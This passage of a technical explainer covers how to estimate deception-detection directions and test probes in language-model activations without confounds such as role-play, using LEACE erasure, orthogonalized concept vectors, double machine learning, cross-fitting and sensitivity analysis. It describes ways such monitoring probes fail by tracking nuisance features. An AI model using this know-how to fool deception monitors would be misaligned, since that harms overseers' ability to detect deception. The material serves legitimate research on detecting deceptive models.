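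In the running example without noise, the best classifier for role-play uses only the second coordinate, because deception doesn't affect that coordinate. Removing it leaves the first, where role-play still shifts the activation by 1.2. The next round removes the first coordinate too, and the deception signal is lost with it. The second round is needed because the method projects out role-play's filter, but role-play's pattern extends beyond the filter's direction. A real model has more coordinates to spare, but the damage adds up. *LEACE* (2023) used 20 rounds to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from a small language model called BERT, which removed 360 dimensions. A classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one.

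Projecting off the difference in means is more efficient. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed other words' nearest neighbours less. However, the iterative method did better on one test of gender bias.

*LEACE* explains why one projection is enough by proving when linear probes fail. Under every convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, linear predictors of z do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of z. Replacing each activation with its class average changes a linear predictor's output to its average output for that class, which can't increase the expected loss when the loss is convex. If the class averages are equal, the predictor now gives the same output for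 every example, so the original predictor was no better than a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to a constant logistic predictor lowers its loss.

Many edits make the averages equal. The method that the paper introduces, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no nuisance variable with difference in means r, its formula reduces to

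h′ = h − [g · (h − average h)] r, where g = Σ⁻¹r / (r · Σ⁻¹r).

The method uses the vector g as a filter to estimate how much of the nuisance is present, then subtracts it along the pattern r. Projecting off r also subtracts along r, but uses r as the filter too. The paper gives an example in which one coordinate is random and the other is the sum of the first and the label. Projecting off the difference in means deletes the second coordinate. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, which is equally uninformative about the label but halves the average squared change. According to *MidSteer* (2026), a common way of erasing a concept by steering is the same as LEACE when the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

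LEACE needs z only for fitting and can then edit new activations without it. If z is available for every example, an even smaller edit makes the averages equal. *LEACE* proves that the smallest such edit is to partial z out of h, which means regressing h on z and keeping the residual, with the overall average added back. The regression method also partials z out of the label, which matters when the label and z are correlated.

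### What erasing role-play does to deception

In the running example, LEACE subtracts r = b + 0.8a for role-play and so removes some deception along with it. Without noise, each edited activation equals the overall average plus a times the residual label ỹ from the adjustment by hand. The four groups' positions along a, relative to the average, are:

| Example | Before erasure, ignoring role-play's own effect | After erasure |
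|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, role-play | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive, no role-play | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Honest, role-play | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Honest, no role-play | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The average is now the same with and without role-play, as the theorem requires. But the two largest groups, deceptive role-play and honest examples without role-play, are only 0.2 apart instead of 1. Role-play is also still visible among the deceptive examples, where it lowers the position from 0.9 to 0.1.

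*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score averages higher for deceptive examples than for honest ones, and role-play makes no difference within either group. Since 90% of role-play examples are deceptive and only 10% of the others are, role-play examples have a higher average overall. Erasure makes the averages for role-play and other examples equal, so the score must either stop distinguishing deception or start depending on role-play among examples with the same label.

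If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, we can calculate how much erasure lowers the AUROC. Let β be the share of role-play examples that are deceptive minus the share of other examples that are deceptive, here 0.8. A pair follows the association between role-play and deception if it compares a deceptive role-play example with an honest example without role-play. Erasure multiplies the separation in these pairs by 1 − β. In the opposite pairs, which compare a deceptive example without role-play with an honest role-play example, it multiplies the separation by 1 + β. If deceptive and honest examples are two standard deviations apart before erasure, the overall AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.67, because 81% of the pairs follow the association.

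He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. It also reversed which cases the probe detected more easily, from treated to untreated ones. The AUROC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that linear probes couldn't detect. LEACE reduced performance much less on photographs of faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated.

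Their alternative removes the differences in means within each class of the label, such as the difference between treated and untreated collapsed lungs. After this edit, the linear probe kept an AUROC of 0.865. Another linear probe, given the diagnosis, detected the tube about as well after this edit (AUROC 0.624) as after LEACE (0.606), compared with 0.822 on the original data.

In the running example, the difference within each class is b, so this version subtracts along b and leaves a probe that doesn't respond to role-play. This suits a detector, but it doesn't produce a steering vector. Without noise, the difference in means between deceptive and honest examples is still d after the edit, because the method is designed to keep the part of role-play that the label predicts.

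He and colleagues also tested subtracting the regression of the embeddings on the nuisance variable, the smallest erasure described above. This made it easier for a neural network to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original embeddings. The subtraction shifts every example with a tube by the same vector, and when that shift is too large for the example's class, it helps reveal the tube. Residual activations are useful for estimating a direction together with residual labels, but they are not cleaned data for training an ordinary probe.

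### Making concept vectors perpendicular to one another

Several studies apply projection to a whole set of concept vectors and then use the resulting vectors for both detection and steering. In Ma's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B plays a game in which it decides how much money to give to another player. Ma randomizes the persona's age and gender, the framing of the game and whether the players will meet, and computes a difference in means for each variable. Randomization already balances the other variables in each comparison, apart from chance differences, so partialling them out would change little. Projecting the gender vector off the age vector therefore mainly removes overlap in how the model represents age and gender.

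Ma projects the age vector out of the gender vector because the model may associate "female" with "younger", and the aim is to change gender without shifting the activation along the age direction. Adding the projected vector does leave the score along the age vector unchanged. Whether it also leaves unchanged the age that later layers read depends on the filter they use. If they use the age vector itself, the age they read stays the same. If they use a filter that already discounts gender, the projected vector changes the age they read, whereas the original gender vector would not have.

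This can't be settled from the steering results, because Ma adds only the component of each projected vector that lies along a "decision vector", the difference in means between giving $10 and giving nothing. At any layer, the vectors added for gender and age therefore lie on the same line and differ only in length and sign. Partialling out would be more useful for the decision vector, because the model chose how much to give, so personas and framings may differ between the generous and the selfish trials.

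In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) study jealousy in eight models. They extract one vector for a rival's superiority and another for how much the area of competition matters to the narrator. As a control, they add a vector for whether the story takes place on Tuesday or Thursday. Each vector comes from up to 200 pairs of short stories that differ, as far as possible, only in that factor. They then project the other two vectors out of each one.

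Projecting every vector off all the others produces a set of filters, since each score is unaffected by movement along the other original vectors. Filters suit Shou and Guan's first task, which is to score new stories and regress a jealousy score on the factor scores. Superiority and relevance received large weights and the weekday almost none. The projected vectors span the same space as the originals, so the projection changes only the weights on the factors, not how well the regression fits.

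In steering experiments with the projected vectors, adding superiority or relevance raised the models' jealousy ratings, subtracting either lowered them, and the weekday control vector had little effect. The vectors clearly influence jealousy, but a filter for superiority may also subtract some relevance, as a − 0.3b subtracts role-play. The weekday control doesn't test for that. A direct test would be to steer on superiority and ask the model to rate relevance.

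Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, have steering as their main goal. They work with image classifiers, in which the direction for "necktie" resembles the one for "beard" because both are common in photographs of men. They start from a difference in means for each concept and then adjust all the directions together, minimizing

fitting error + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

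where the rows of C are the concept directions. The second term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and α sets how much that counts. A variant penalizes chosen pairs more heavily.

In tests on faces and artificial birds, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular while their AUROCs changed little. Steering also improved. When used to add a necktie to an image, the adjusted direction brought in fewer correlated features, such as a moustache, than the original direction did.

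The original directions mixed concepts that appeared together in the photographs, so this improvement doesn't show that the right directions are perpendicular. Zhou and Gerych's joint regression would also remove the effect of co-occurrence, without forcing the directions to be perpendicular. AUROC measures how well a direction detects the concept, so a stable AUROC doesn't show that the direction is right for steering.

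Adjusting both vectors can still be better than projecting one off the other. In the running example, rotating the two naive directions away from each other by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives a deception direction with a cosine of 0.99 to a, compared with 0.62 for the one-sided projection. The role-play direction is less accurate, with a cosine of 0.88 to b. The true directions are 53 degrees apart, so no perpendicular pair can match both.

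## What does double machine learning add?

The regression behind the adjusted direction assumes that each nuisance variable affects the activations linearly. This is harmless for a yes-or-no property such as role-play, because a line can fit any two values. It may be wrong for length, because activations might differ greatly between a one-word answer and a paragraph but hardly at all between a paragraph and a page. Topic, persona and style can also interact, so that a formal tone affects activations differently in medical and legal answers.

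A linear control can miss a confound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a dataset has 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long answers, with the three lengths evenly spaced. Deceptive answers make up 80 of the medium group, 20 of the short group and 20 of the long group. Deception moves the activation by (1, 0), and medium length moves it by (0, 3). The difference in means is (1, 1.67), which mostly reflects length. Regressing the activations on the label and length together gives the same vector, because deceptive and honest answers have the same average length, so a linear length term doesn't change the estimate for deception. Giving each of the three lengths its own term in the regression yields (1, 0).

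A regression can't estimate a separate term for every combination of token count, topic, persona and style, because most combinations would occur once or never. Machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, can learn complicated effects from sparse data. Double machine learning (DML) uses such methods to partial out the confounds, and limits how much their errors affect the estimated concept direction.

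### The partially linear model

Let z now stand for all the nuisance variables together. The partially linear model consists of two equations:

h = a·y + g(z) + e

y = m(z) + v.

The function g(z) is the effect of the nuisance variables on the activations, and it can take any shape. The function m(z) is the share of deceptive examples among those with nuisance values z. The error e averages zero at every combination of y and z, and the error v averages zero at every z. The model no longer assumes that z has a linear effect, but it still assumes that deception moves the activations by the same vector a at every value of z.

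To estimate a, write ℓ(z) for the average activation at z. Averaging the first equation gives ℓ(z) = a·m(z) + g(z), and subtracting this from the same equation gives

h − ℓ(z) = a·(y − m(z)) + e.

The equation no longer contains the unknown function g. It has the residual activation on the left and the residual label on the right, as in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, so the formula for a is again the average of ỹ·h̃ divided by the average of ỹ². The only change is that the residuals come from flexible predictions instead of linear ones.

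This residual-on-residual estimator comes from Robinson (1988), *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*. Assuming the wrong formula for g generally makes the estimate of a inconsistent, so more data doesn't remove the error. Flexible estimates avoid that problem but converge slowly. Robinson showed that even with flexible estimates of m and ℓ, the estimate of a can still converge at the usual 1/√n rate, at which four times as much data halves the error.

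The classical theory required limits on how complex the nuisance models could be, which ruled out many machine-learning methods. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) removed most of those limits in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* by combining estimators like Robinson's with a particular way of splitting the data.

### Why not just subtract a flexible prediction?

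A more obvious method is to train a flexible model on the honest examples, use it to predict what each deceptive example's activation would have been if it had been honest, and average the differences between the actual and predicted activations. Economists call this a plug-in estimator because it puts the estimated g into the formula as if it were the true one. Its weakness is that any average error in these predictions becomes an error of the same size in the direction.

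Such errors are systematic because machine-learning methods deliberately simplify the patterns they find, which is called regularization, to avoid fitting noise. Their error typically shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so the bias becomes large relative to the random error as the dataset grows. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated this with a random forest, using a true nuisance effect that was a smooth function of a few variables and should have been easy to learn. The plug-in estimates were still badly biased, while double machine learning was approximately unbiased on the same data.

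To see why, suppose that each nuisance model in the running example gets the overall average right but misses a fixed share of the difference between role-play and other examples. The table shows how much of the role-play direction b remains in the estimate per unit of the deception direction a.

| Share of the difference missed | Plug-in | Residual labels, raw activations | Residual labels, residual activations |
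|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0055 |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.0002 |

The methods hardly differ when the nuisance models are poor, and if a model misses everything, every method gives the difference in means. Halving the share missed halves the plug-in bias, but once that share is small, halving it cuts the bias in the last column to about a quarter.

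The third column shows that with a flexible model, the activations need to be residualized as well as the label. In linear regression, partialling z out of the label alone gave the right direction because least squares makes the residual label exactly uncorrelated with z. A flexible model's residual label still contains some z, so using the raw activations brings role-play back into the direction.

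### Neyman orthogonality

The bias in the last column falls so quickly because the estimator has a property called Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959. It has nothing to do with making vectors perpendicular in activation space. It concerns the estimator's score, an expression whose average is zero at the true values. Robinson's estimator sets the sample average of this score to zero:

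ψ = [h − ℓ(z) − a·(y − m(z))]·(y − m(z)).

At the true values, the term in square brackets is e and the last factor is v, so the average of ψ is zero. A score is Neyman orthogonal if small errors in the nuisance functions leave that average unchanged to first order. To check this, replace ℓ with ℓ + tΔℓ and m with m + tΔm, where Δℓ and Δm are arbitrary errors that depend on z and t sets their size. Differentiating the average of ψ with respect to t, at t = 0, gives

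average of (−Δℓ·v + a·Δm·v − Δm·e).

Each error depends only on z, and both v and e average to zero at every z, so all three terms average to zero and the score is Neyman orthogonal.

The plug-in score, [h − g(z) − a·y]·y, fails the same check. An error Δg in g changes the score by −Δg(z)·y, which averages to −Δg(z)·m(z), and this is generally not zero. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, compare this to omitted variable bias, since any error in g that correlates with the label biases the estimate.

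Multiplying out the orthogonal score shows what the errors still do. With t = 1, its average is

average of (Δℓ·Δm) − a × average of (Δm²).

Every remaining term is a product of two errors, so if each error shrinks to 10% of its original size, each product shrinks to 1%. Chen, Kennedy and Balakrishnan (2026) describe this in *On the Equivalence between Neyman Orthogonality and Pathwise Differentiability* as bias entering only at second order. The second product points along *a*, so an error in the label model alone changes the estimated vector's length but not its direction. Only errors shared by the label and activation models can change the direction, and if the two models' errors remain related, that change persists however large the dataset is.

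### Cross-fitting

The check above assumes that the errors Δℓ and Δm are unrelated to the examples in the average, which is false if the nuisance models were trained on those examples. A flexible model partly memorizes its training data, so its prediction for a deceptive example contains some of that example's deception signal, and subtracting the prediction removes that part of the signal. If the model memorizes some coordinates of the activation more closely than others, the estimate changes direction as well as length.

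Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed a case in which the nuisance estimate was almost perfect but included a tiny fraction of each example's own deviation from the true function. The resulting estimates were clearly biased. Making the predictions on examples not used to fit the nuisance model removed the bias.

Cross-fitting uses every example both to train the nuisance models and to fit the final regression, whereas a single split into halves would use each half for only one of these. With 1,000 examples in five folds (groups) of 200, a researcher trains the nuisance models on 800 examples and computes residuals for the remaining 200. Repeating this for each fold gives every example a residual from models that were not trained on it. The final regression uses all 1,000 residuals. In the experience of Chernozhukov and colleagues, four or five folds work better than two.

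Ahrens and colleagues isolated the effect of cross-fitting in a simulation of a related problem, instrumental-variable estimation. They used boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence, to predict a treatment from 200 variables, only six of which mattered. The true effect was zero, and the score was Neyman orthogonal both with and without cross-fitting. Without cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero.

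The folds need to be independent. Ahrens and colleagues note that when data follow the same people over time, each person's records should stay in one fold. Deception datasets similarly often contain many examples made from one question or prompt template. If versions of the same question fall in different folds, the nuisance models can still memorize part of what they should predict.

### How accurate do the nuisance models have to be?

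With orthogonality and cross-fitting, the nuisance models' errors affect the estimate only through products of those errors. These products must shrink faster than the estimate's random error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). It is enough for both models' errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because n^(−1/4) × n^(−1/4) = n^(−1/2). This is much slower than the usual n^(−1/2) rate. At 10,000 examples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 while n^(−1/2) is 0.01, and halving n^(−1/4) takes 16 times as much data.

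For Robinson's score, Chernozhukov and colleagues give a more exact condition:

(error of m) × (error of m + error of ℓ) must be small compared with n^(−1/2).

An accurate label model can therefore make up for a crude activation model, but not the other way round, because the error of m also appears squared. In the best case, the researcher has assigned honest and deceptive instructions at random within each kind of prompt, and so knows m exactly. The activation model then only has to converge, however slowly.

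The condition describes what happens as a dataset grows, so a single dataset can't confirm it. Ahrens and colleagues warn that it may not hold for machine-learning methods with their default settings, and that no known method meets it for a function of many variables unless the function has some simplifying structure. When they re-estimated how pay affects how quickly jobs are filled on an online labour market, using the text of the job descriptions as controls, reasonable choices of method led to substantively different conclusions. Cross-fitting provides a partial check, because its residuals show how well each nuisance model predicts new examples.

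Topic and style also don't come as numbers. One option is to use an embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the text, as the control. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias from replacing the text with an embedding is again an average product of two errors, the error this adds in predicting the outcome and the error it adds in the weights that make the treated and untreated groups comparable. Their example is a cardigan sold in several colours at different prices. If the embedding loses some of the information about colour, the estimated effect of price on demand will be wrong when colour affects both price and demand, but not when it affects only one of them.

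For a concept direction, this means an embedding can discard a persona's vocabulary if that vocabulary doesn't help predict the label or doesn't show in the activations. An embedding can also keep too much information, as when it is computed from the deceptive answer itself and may reveal the lie. If the controls predict the label perfectly, the residual labels are all zero and the direction can't be estimated.

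### Estimating a concept direction

To estimate a direction, each coordinate of the activation becomes an outcome, the concept label becomes the treatment, and the nuisance variables become the controls:

1. Run the language model on every example, and record the activation h at one layer and token, the label y and the nuisance variables z.
2. Divide the examples into five folds at random, keeping those from the same question or template together.
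3. For each fold, train one model to predict y from z and another to predict h from z, using only the other four folds.
4. Subtract the predictions from the labels and activations in the fold that was left out, which gives ỹ and h̃.
5. Pool the residuals from all the folds. For each coordinate j, divide the sum of ỹ·h̃ⱼ by the sum of ỹ².
6. Stack the results into a vector, which is the estimate of a.
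7. Repeat with several other random divisions, and take the median of each coordinate, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky split.

With 4,096 coordinates and five folds, fitting a separate activation model for each coordinate would require 20,480 models. A single model that predicts the whole vector is more practical. The label model deserves the most care because all coordinates share it, so an error in it can affect all of them.

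Double machine learning does not improve on ordinary regression when there is a single yes-or-no nuisance variable, because ordinary regression can already represent any effect of such a variable. The same is true for a few personas and prompt types, if the dataset is large enough to give each combination its own term. Double machine learning becomes useful when the nuisance variables are continuous, such as length, when many of them interact, or when they are text.

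The theory guarantees a valid confidence interval for each coordinate of a direction, but the errors of thousands of coordinates still add up, as they do in linear regression. With 4,096 coordinates and a 5% significance level, about 205 would look significant even if the model didn't represent the label. Estimating a single number is an easier way to find out whether an existing direction carries deception or role-play.

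### Testing an existing probe

A researcher who already has a probe can freeze its weights and apply it to new examples. Each example's score, s = w·h + b, then becomes the only outcome:

s = θ·y + g(z) + e.

The coefficient θ is the average difference in score between deceptive and honest examples with the same nuisance values. Double machine learning estimates it as before, with cross-fitting inside the new dataset. The naive comparison is the unadjusted difference between the two groups' average scores.

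In the running example, the difference-in-means probe, scaled to length 1, has a naive gap of 2.34, of which deception contributes θ = 0.84. With 1,000 new examples and noise of 0.5 per coordinate, the 95% confidence interval for θ is about 0.73 to 0.94, provided the nuisance models are accurate. The probe does respond to deception, but much less than the naive gap suggests. Its AUROC among examples with the same kind of prompt would be 0.88.

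At the other extreme, a probe that reads only the second coordinate of the activation has an AUROC of 0.90 without noise, because role-play raises that coordinate and most role-play is deceptive. Its θ is zero because deception doesn't affect that coordinate.

A near-zero coefficient with a narrow confidence interval means that the probe separates the groups through the nuisance variables, or through things that vary with them. If the interval is wide, the test is inconclusive. Even a precise estimate near zero doesn't show that the model has no representation of deception, since another direction may contain one. The near-zero estimate could also come from effects that cancel, for instance if deception raises the score in role-play and lowers it elsewhere.

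A large gap between the naive and adjusted coefficients means that much of the separation is associated with the measured nuisance variables. If deception itself changes those variables, for example by making answers longer, part of the gap is an effect of deception rather than contamination.

A small gap can occur even when the probe's score depends on the nuisance variables. If the new examples had equal amounts of role-play in both groups, the naive and adjusted coefficients would both be 0.84, even though a role-play prompt raises the score by 1.88. The researcher should also measure how the score changes with the nuisance variable when the label stays the same. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) does this for probes of sentiment and occupation in two language models. In three of four settings, methods with statistically equivalent AUROCs differed up to several-fold in how much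 their scores depended on the nuisance variable.

*Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) uses a similar construction to test whether a label and a text are related beyond what the controls explain. It learns a score on one half of the data, then multiplies the score's residuals by the label's residuals on the other half. The products should average zero if there is no such relation.

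Testing the score on the same examples used to learn it would be almost worthless. Suppose we label 1,000 activations by coin flip, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The two groups' averages will differ slightly in every coordinate by chance. These differences form a vector about 0.4 long, so the groups appear four standard deviations apart along it, with an AUROC of 0.998. On new examples, the AUROC is 0.5. Partialling out can't fix this, because the coin flips are independent of the nuisance variables.

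Cross-fitting the nuisance models doesn't fix it either if the direction was chosen using all the examples. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires researchers to select a direction on one part of the data and score it on another. The same rule applies to any other setting they choose by looking at results, such as the layer. For deception data, the two parts should also share no questions or templates, for the same reason that the folds shouldn't.

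### Sood's proposal

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used double machine learning to estimate a deception direction. Researchers have applied the method to language models for other purposes. For example, *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the prompt as the treatment and the user's query as the control. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) has a closer aim, which is to find a concept direction that holds across several environments. It learns one shared direction and a perpendicular adjustment for each environment, but doesn't use flexible nuisance models to partial anything out.

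The closest match is *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025), which combines double machine learning with concept directions but reverses their roles. It studies how a concept in a text affects people, such as how the respectful tone of a campaign message affects voters. The outcome is therefore outside the model, while the activation supplies both the treatment and most of the controls.

The method starts from pairs of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. It computes the difference in activations for each pair and finds the few directions, typically one to ten, that account for most of the variation in these differences. An activation's position along those directions is its concept coordinate, c. Everything perpendicular to them is the residual activation, r. With x for other known facts, such as a voter's age, the model is

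outcome = θ·c + g(x, r) + error.

Double machine learning then partials x and r out of both the outcome and the concept coordinate. The estimand, θ, is the average change in the outcome per unit of c, with x and r fixed. Sood stresses that θ describes one model's representation of respect within the range of observed texts, not a universal effect of respect.

In the running example, controlling for the residual activation r helps remove the role-play confound. If the concept direction is a = (1, 0), then c is the first coordinate and r is the second. Role-play raises c by 1.2, so c alone doesn't measure deception cleanly. But role-play also raises r by 1.6. Without noise, we can therefore identify the role-play examples from r, and partialling r out of c leaves only deception. With noise, r is a less reliable indicator of role-play, so the correction is incomplete.

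Controlling for r can also remove too much. Sood points out that r comes from the same text as c, so if respect works partly by changing other features of the message, θ excludes that part of the effect. If some unmeasured factor influences both c and r, adjusting for r may even introduce bias. The method also requires texts with the same r to differ in c, a condition that is hard to satisfy when r has thousands of coordinates.

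Before any of this, the method checks whether the concept has a usable set of directions at all:

| What the check looks for | How Sood measures it |
|---|---|
| A few directions are enough | How much of the variation in the pairs' differences they explain |
| The directions are stable | The angles between directions from random halves of the pairs, or from different templates |
| They follow the concept | Whether movement along them agrees with ratings of the concept |
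| They are free of other properties | Correlation with changes in length, sentiment or topic, and overlap with other concepts |

If all four results are good, the directions count as clean and the researcher can go on to estimate θ. If the results are moderate, the estimate is exploratory. If the directions are too many, too unstable or unrelated to ratings of the concept, the researcher should conclude that the model has no clean subspace for the concept and should not claim to have isolated it. Few methods for finding concept directions include a way to report that none exists.

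However, the rule for rejection leaves out the fourth check, which matters most for confounds. Suppose the deceptive text in every pair is also a role-play. Each difference is then a + b = (2.2, 1.6), so a single direction explains all the differences, is perfectly stable and always agrees with the deception label. Only the fourth check, which looks for other properties, could reveal the problem, and only if the researcher thought to measure role-play. A bad result on that check prevents a verdict of clean but, as Sood states the rule, doesn't trigger rejection.

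Sood proposes the method without reporting experiments and gives no numerical thresholds for the verdicts. The method also treats the concept directions computed from the pairs as known, so the confidence interval for θ leaves out the uncertainty in those directions. Sood suggests accounting for this by repeating both stages on resampled data, which takes considerable computation.

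## What happens when the nuisance model is wrong?

Double machine learning limits the damage from small errors in the nuisance models, but some errors are large. A linear model can miss a curved relationship entirely, and even a perfect model can't adjust for a property that is recorded wrongly or missing from the data. The damage depends on how large the errors are, whether the two nuisance models make the same mistakes, and how much of the label's variation remains after partialling out.

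### The remaining bias

Suppose a researcher uses double machine learning to estimate the effect θ of deception on a probe's score s. As before, v is the label's true residual, and Δm and Δℓ are the nuisance models' errors in predicting the label and the outcome, which is now s. The expansion of the Neyman orthogonal score, with θ in place of a, showed that these errors leave an average of

E[Δℓ·Δm] − θ·E[Δm²],

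where E[ ] is an average over examples. The estimate differs from θ by this amount divided by the average of ỹ². Since ỹ = v − Δm and v averages to zero at every z, the average of ỹ² is E[v²] + E[Δm²]. This gives

bias = (E[Δℓ·Δm] − θ·E[Δm²]) / (E[v²] + E[Δm²]).

The same formula holds for a concept direction, with the vector a in place of θ and the activation in place of the score.

Suppose the true effect is zero and E[v²] is 0.09, as in the running example. If both models have typical errors of 0.03 and those errors always match, the bias is 0.0009/0.0909, or about 0.01. Making the errors ten times as large raises the bias about fiftyfold, to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. If those larger errors are unrelated to each other, E[Δℓ·Δm] is zero and so is the bias. When the true effect isn't zero, though, an error of 0.3 in the label model alone would halve the estimate.

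The errors may line up less than one would expect. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) re-examine whether higher minimum wages reduced teenage employment in American counties. The counties that raised their minimum wage differed considerably from the others in population, education and poverty, yet adjusting for such characteristics changed the estimated effect only from −2.8% to −3.7%. They split the difference into four factors:

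0.0089 = 0.194 × 0.117 × 2.548 × 0.154.

The second factor measures how strongly the characteristics relate to employment trends, the third measures how strongly they relate to which counties raised their minimum wage, and the fourth sets the scale. The first factor, 0.194, is the correlation between these two relationships. If the correlation had been 1, leaving out the characteristics would have changed the estimate by 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the estimated effect.

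### A straight line through a curved relationship

The example with short, medium and long answers showed that a linear control can miss a confound. When length is continuous, the bias formula gives the size of the error. Let y be a graded rating of how deceptive an answer is, and let z be the answer's length, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose that unusually short and unusually long answers both get higher ratings:

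y = z² + v, where v has variance 2.

The probe responds only to unusual length, so its score is s = z² and the true effect of deception is zero.

By symmetry, linear regressions of y and s on z both find a slope of zero, so linear residualization subtracts only the averages. In terms of the formula, both models predict 1 where they should predict z², so Δm and Δℓ both equal 1 − z² and are perfectly aligned. The average of (1 − z²)² is 2, which gives

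bias = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

The unadjusted estimate is also 0.5. Collecting more data or cross-fitting the linear model doesn't change it. Checking that the residuals are uncorrelated with length doesn't help either, since linear regression guarantees this. A better check is whether a flexible model can predict the residuals from length. Adding z² to the nuisance models removes the bias. Models that capture only half of the curve leave a bias of 0.2, and models that capture 90% leave 0.01.

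The curve matters here because it affects the label and the score in the same way. *Long Story Short* gives an example in which the treatment equals z², where z is an omitted variable, and the outcome is the treatment's effect plus z. Leaving out z causes no bias, even though z accounts for all the variation in the treatment and the outcome, because z and z² are uncorrelated.

A ridge penalty shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero, so even a model of the right form can miss part of a relationship. Ahrens and colleagues use the term "regularization bias" for the effect of such errors on the final estimate.

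The penalty that predicts best may be too strong for adjustment when many weak nuisance variables add up to a strong confound. Suppose that uncorrelated style features contribute equally and together explain half the variance of a graded label, and that there are 2,000 training examples. With 100 features, the best-predicting penalty shrinks each coefficient by about 5%. With 1,000 features, it shrinks each by 33%, because each effect is harder to distinguish from noise. If a probe's score depends on these features just as the label does, but not on deception, the estimated effect is about 0.002 with 100 features and 0.08 with 1,000, compared with 0.5 in both cases without adjustment.

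### Errors in the nuisance labels

A language model or a human reader usually has to judge whether an example is role-play, and some of those judgements will be wrong. If 10% of the role-play labels in the running example are flipped at random, adjustment reduces the contamination only from 0.8b to 0.49b, a drop of about 39%, even though 90% of the labels are still correct.

Of 1,000 examples, 410 are deceptive and now labelled as role-play, and 405 of these really are role-play. Another 90 are honest and labelled as role-play, but only 45 of these really are. The other 45 are mislabelled examples from the much larger group of honest answers without role-play. So among examples labelled as role-play, 99% of the deceptive ones and 50% of the honest ones really are role-play. Among examples labelled as not role-play, the shares are 50% and 1%. The difference is 0.49 in both cases, so the estimated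 direction is a + 0.49b.

In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) summarize omitted variable bias as a confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The impact here is b, and the imbalance is the difference in true role-play that remains after adjusting for the recorded labels. It grows quickly even at low error rates:

| Share of role-play labels flipped | Contamination after adjustment |
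|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08b |
| 5% | 0.32b |
| 10% | 0.49b |
| 20% | 0.67b |

Better labels reduce the contamination, but a more flexible nuisance model doesn't, because the recorded label doesn't contain the missing information. If two judges each mislabel 10% of examples, independently of each other, keeping only the examples on which they agree reduces the contamination to about 0.10b and discards 18% of the data. The improvement is smaller if both judges tend to misread the same examples, as two similar language models might. The effect of errors that depend on the concept label is harder to predict. For instance, if a judge detects role-play more often when the answer is deceptive, the bias could be larger or smaller than in the table.

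### Confounds nobody measured

Researchers can't adjust for a property they didn't record, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett describe an omitted variable by two shares of variance. Applied to a probe, R²(y) is the share of the label's remaining variance that the omitted variable explains, after adjustment for the measured nuisance variables. R²(s) is the share it explains of the variance in the score that the label and the measured variables leave unexplained. For linear regression, the size of the bias is exactly

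|bias| = √[R²(s) · R²(y) / (1 − R²(y))] × (standard deviation of the unexplained score) / (standard deviation of ỹ).

A variable that explains all the rest of the score contributes a factor of only 1, but the factor for the label grows without limit as R²(y) approaches 1.

Their robustness value, RV, condenses this into one number. It is the share of remaining variance that an omitted variable would have to explain in both the label and the score to reduce the estimate to zero. It solves

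RV / √(1 − RV) = |t| / √df,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of examples minus the number of coefficients.

Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a survey of refugees from Darfur. People injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable toward peace than others from the same village. The estimated difference is 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9%. A weaker confounder, explaining 7.6% of the residual variance in both injury and attitudes, could make the result statistically insignificant.

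Gender is the benchmark for judging whether such a confounder is plausible, because it was arguably the main characteristic that affected who was attacked within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would leave 77% of the estimate, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

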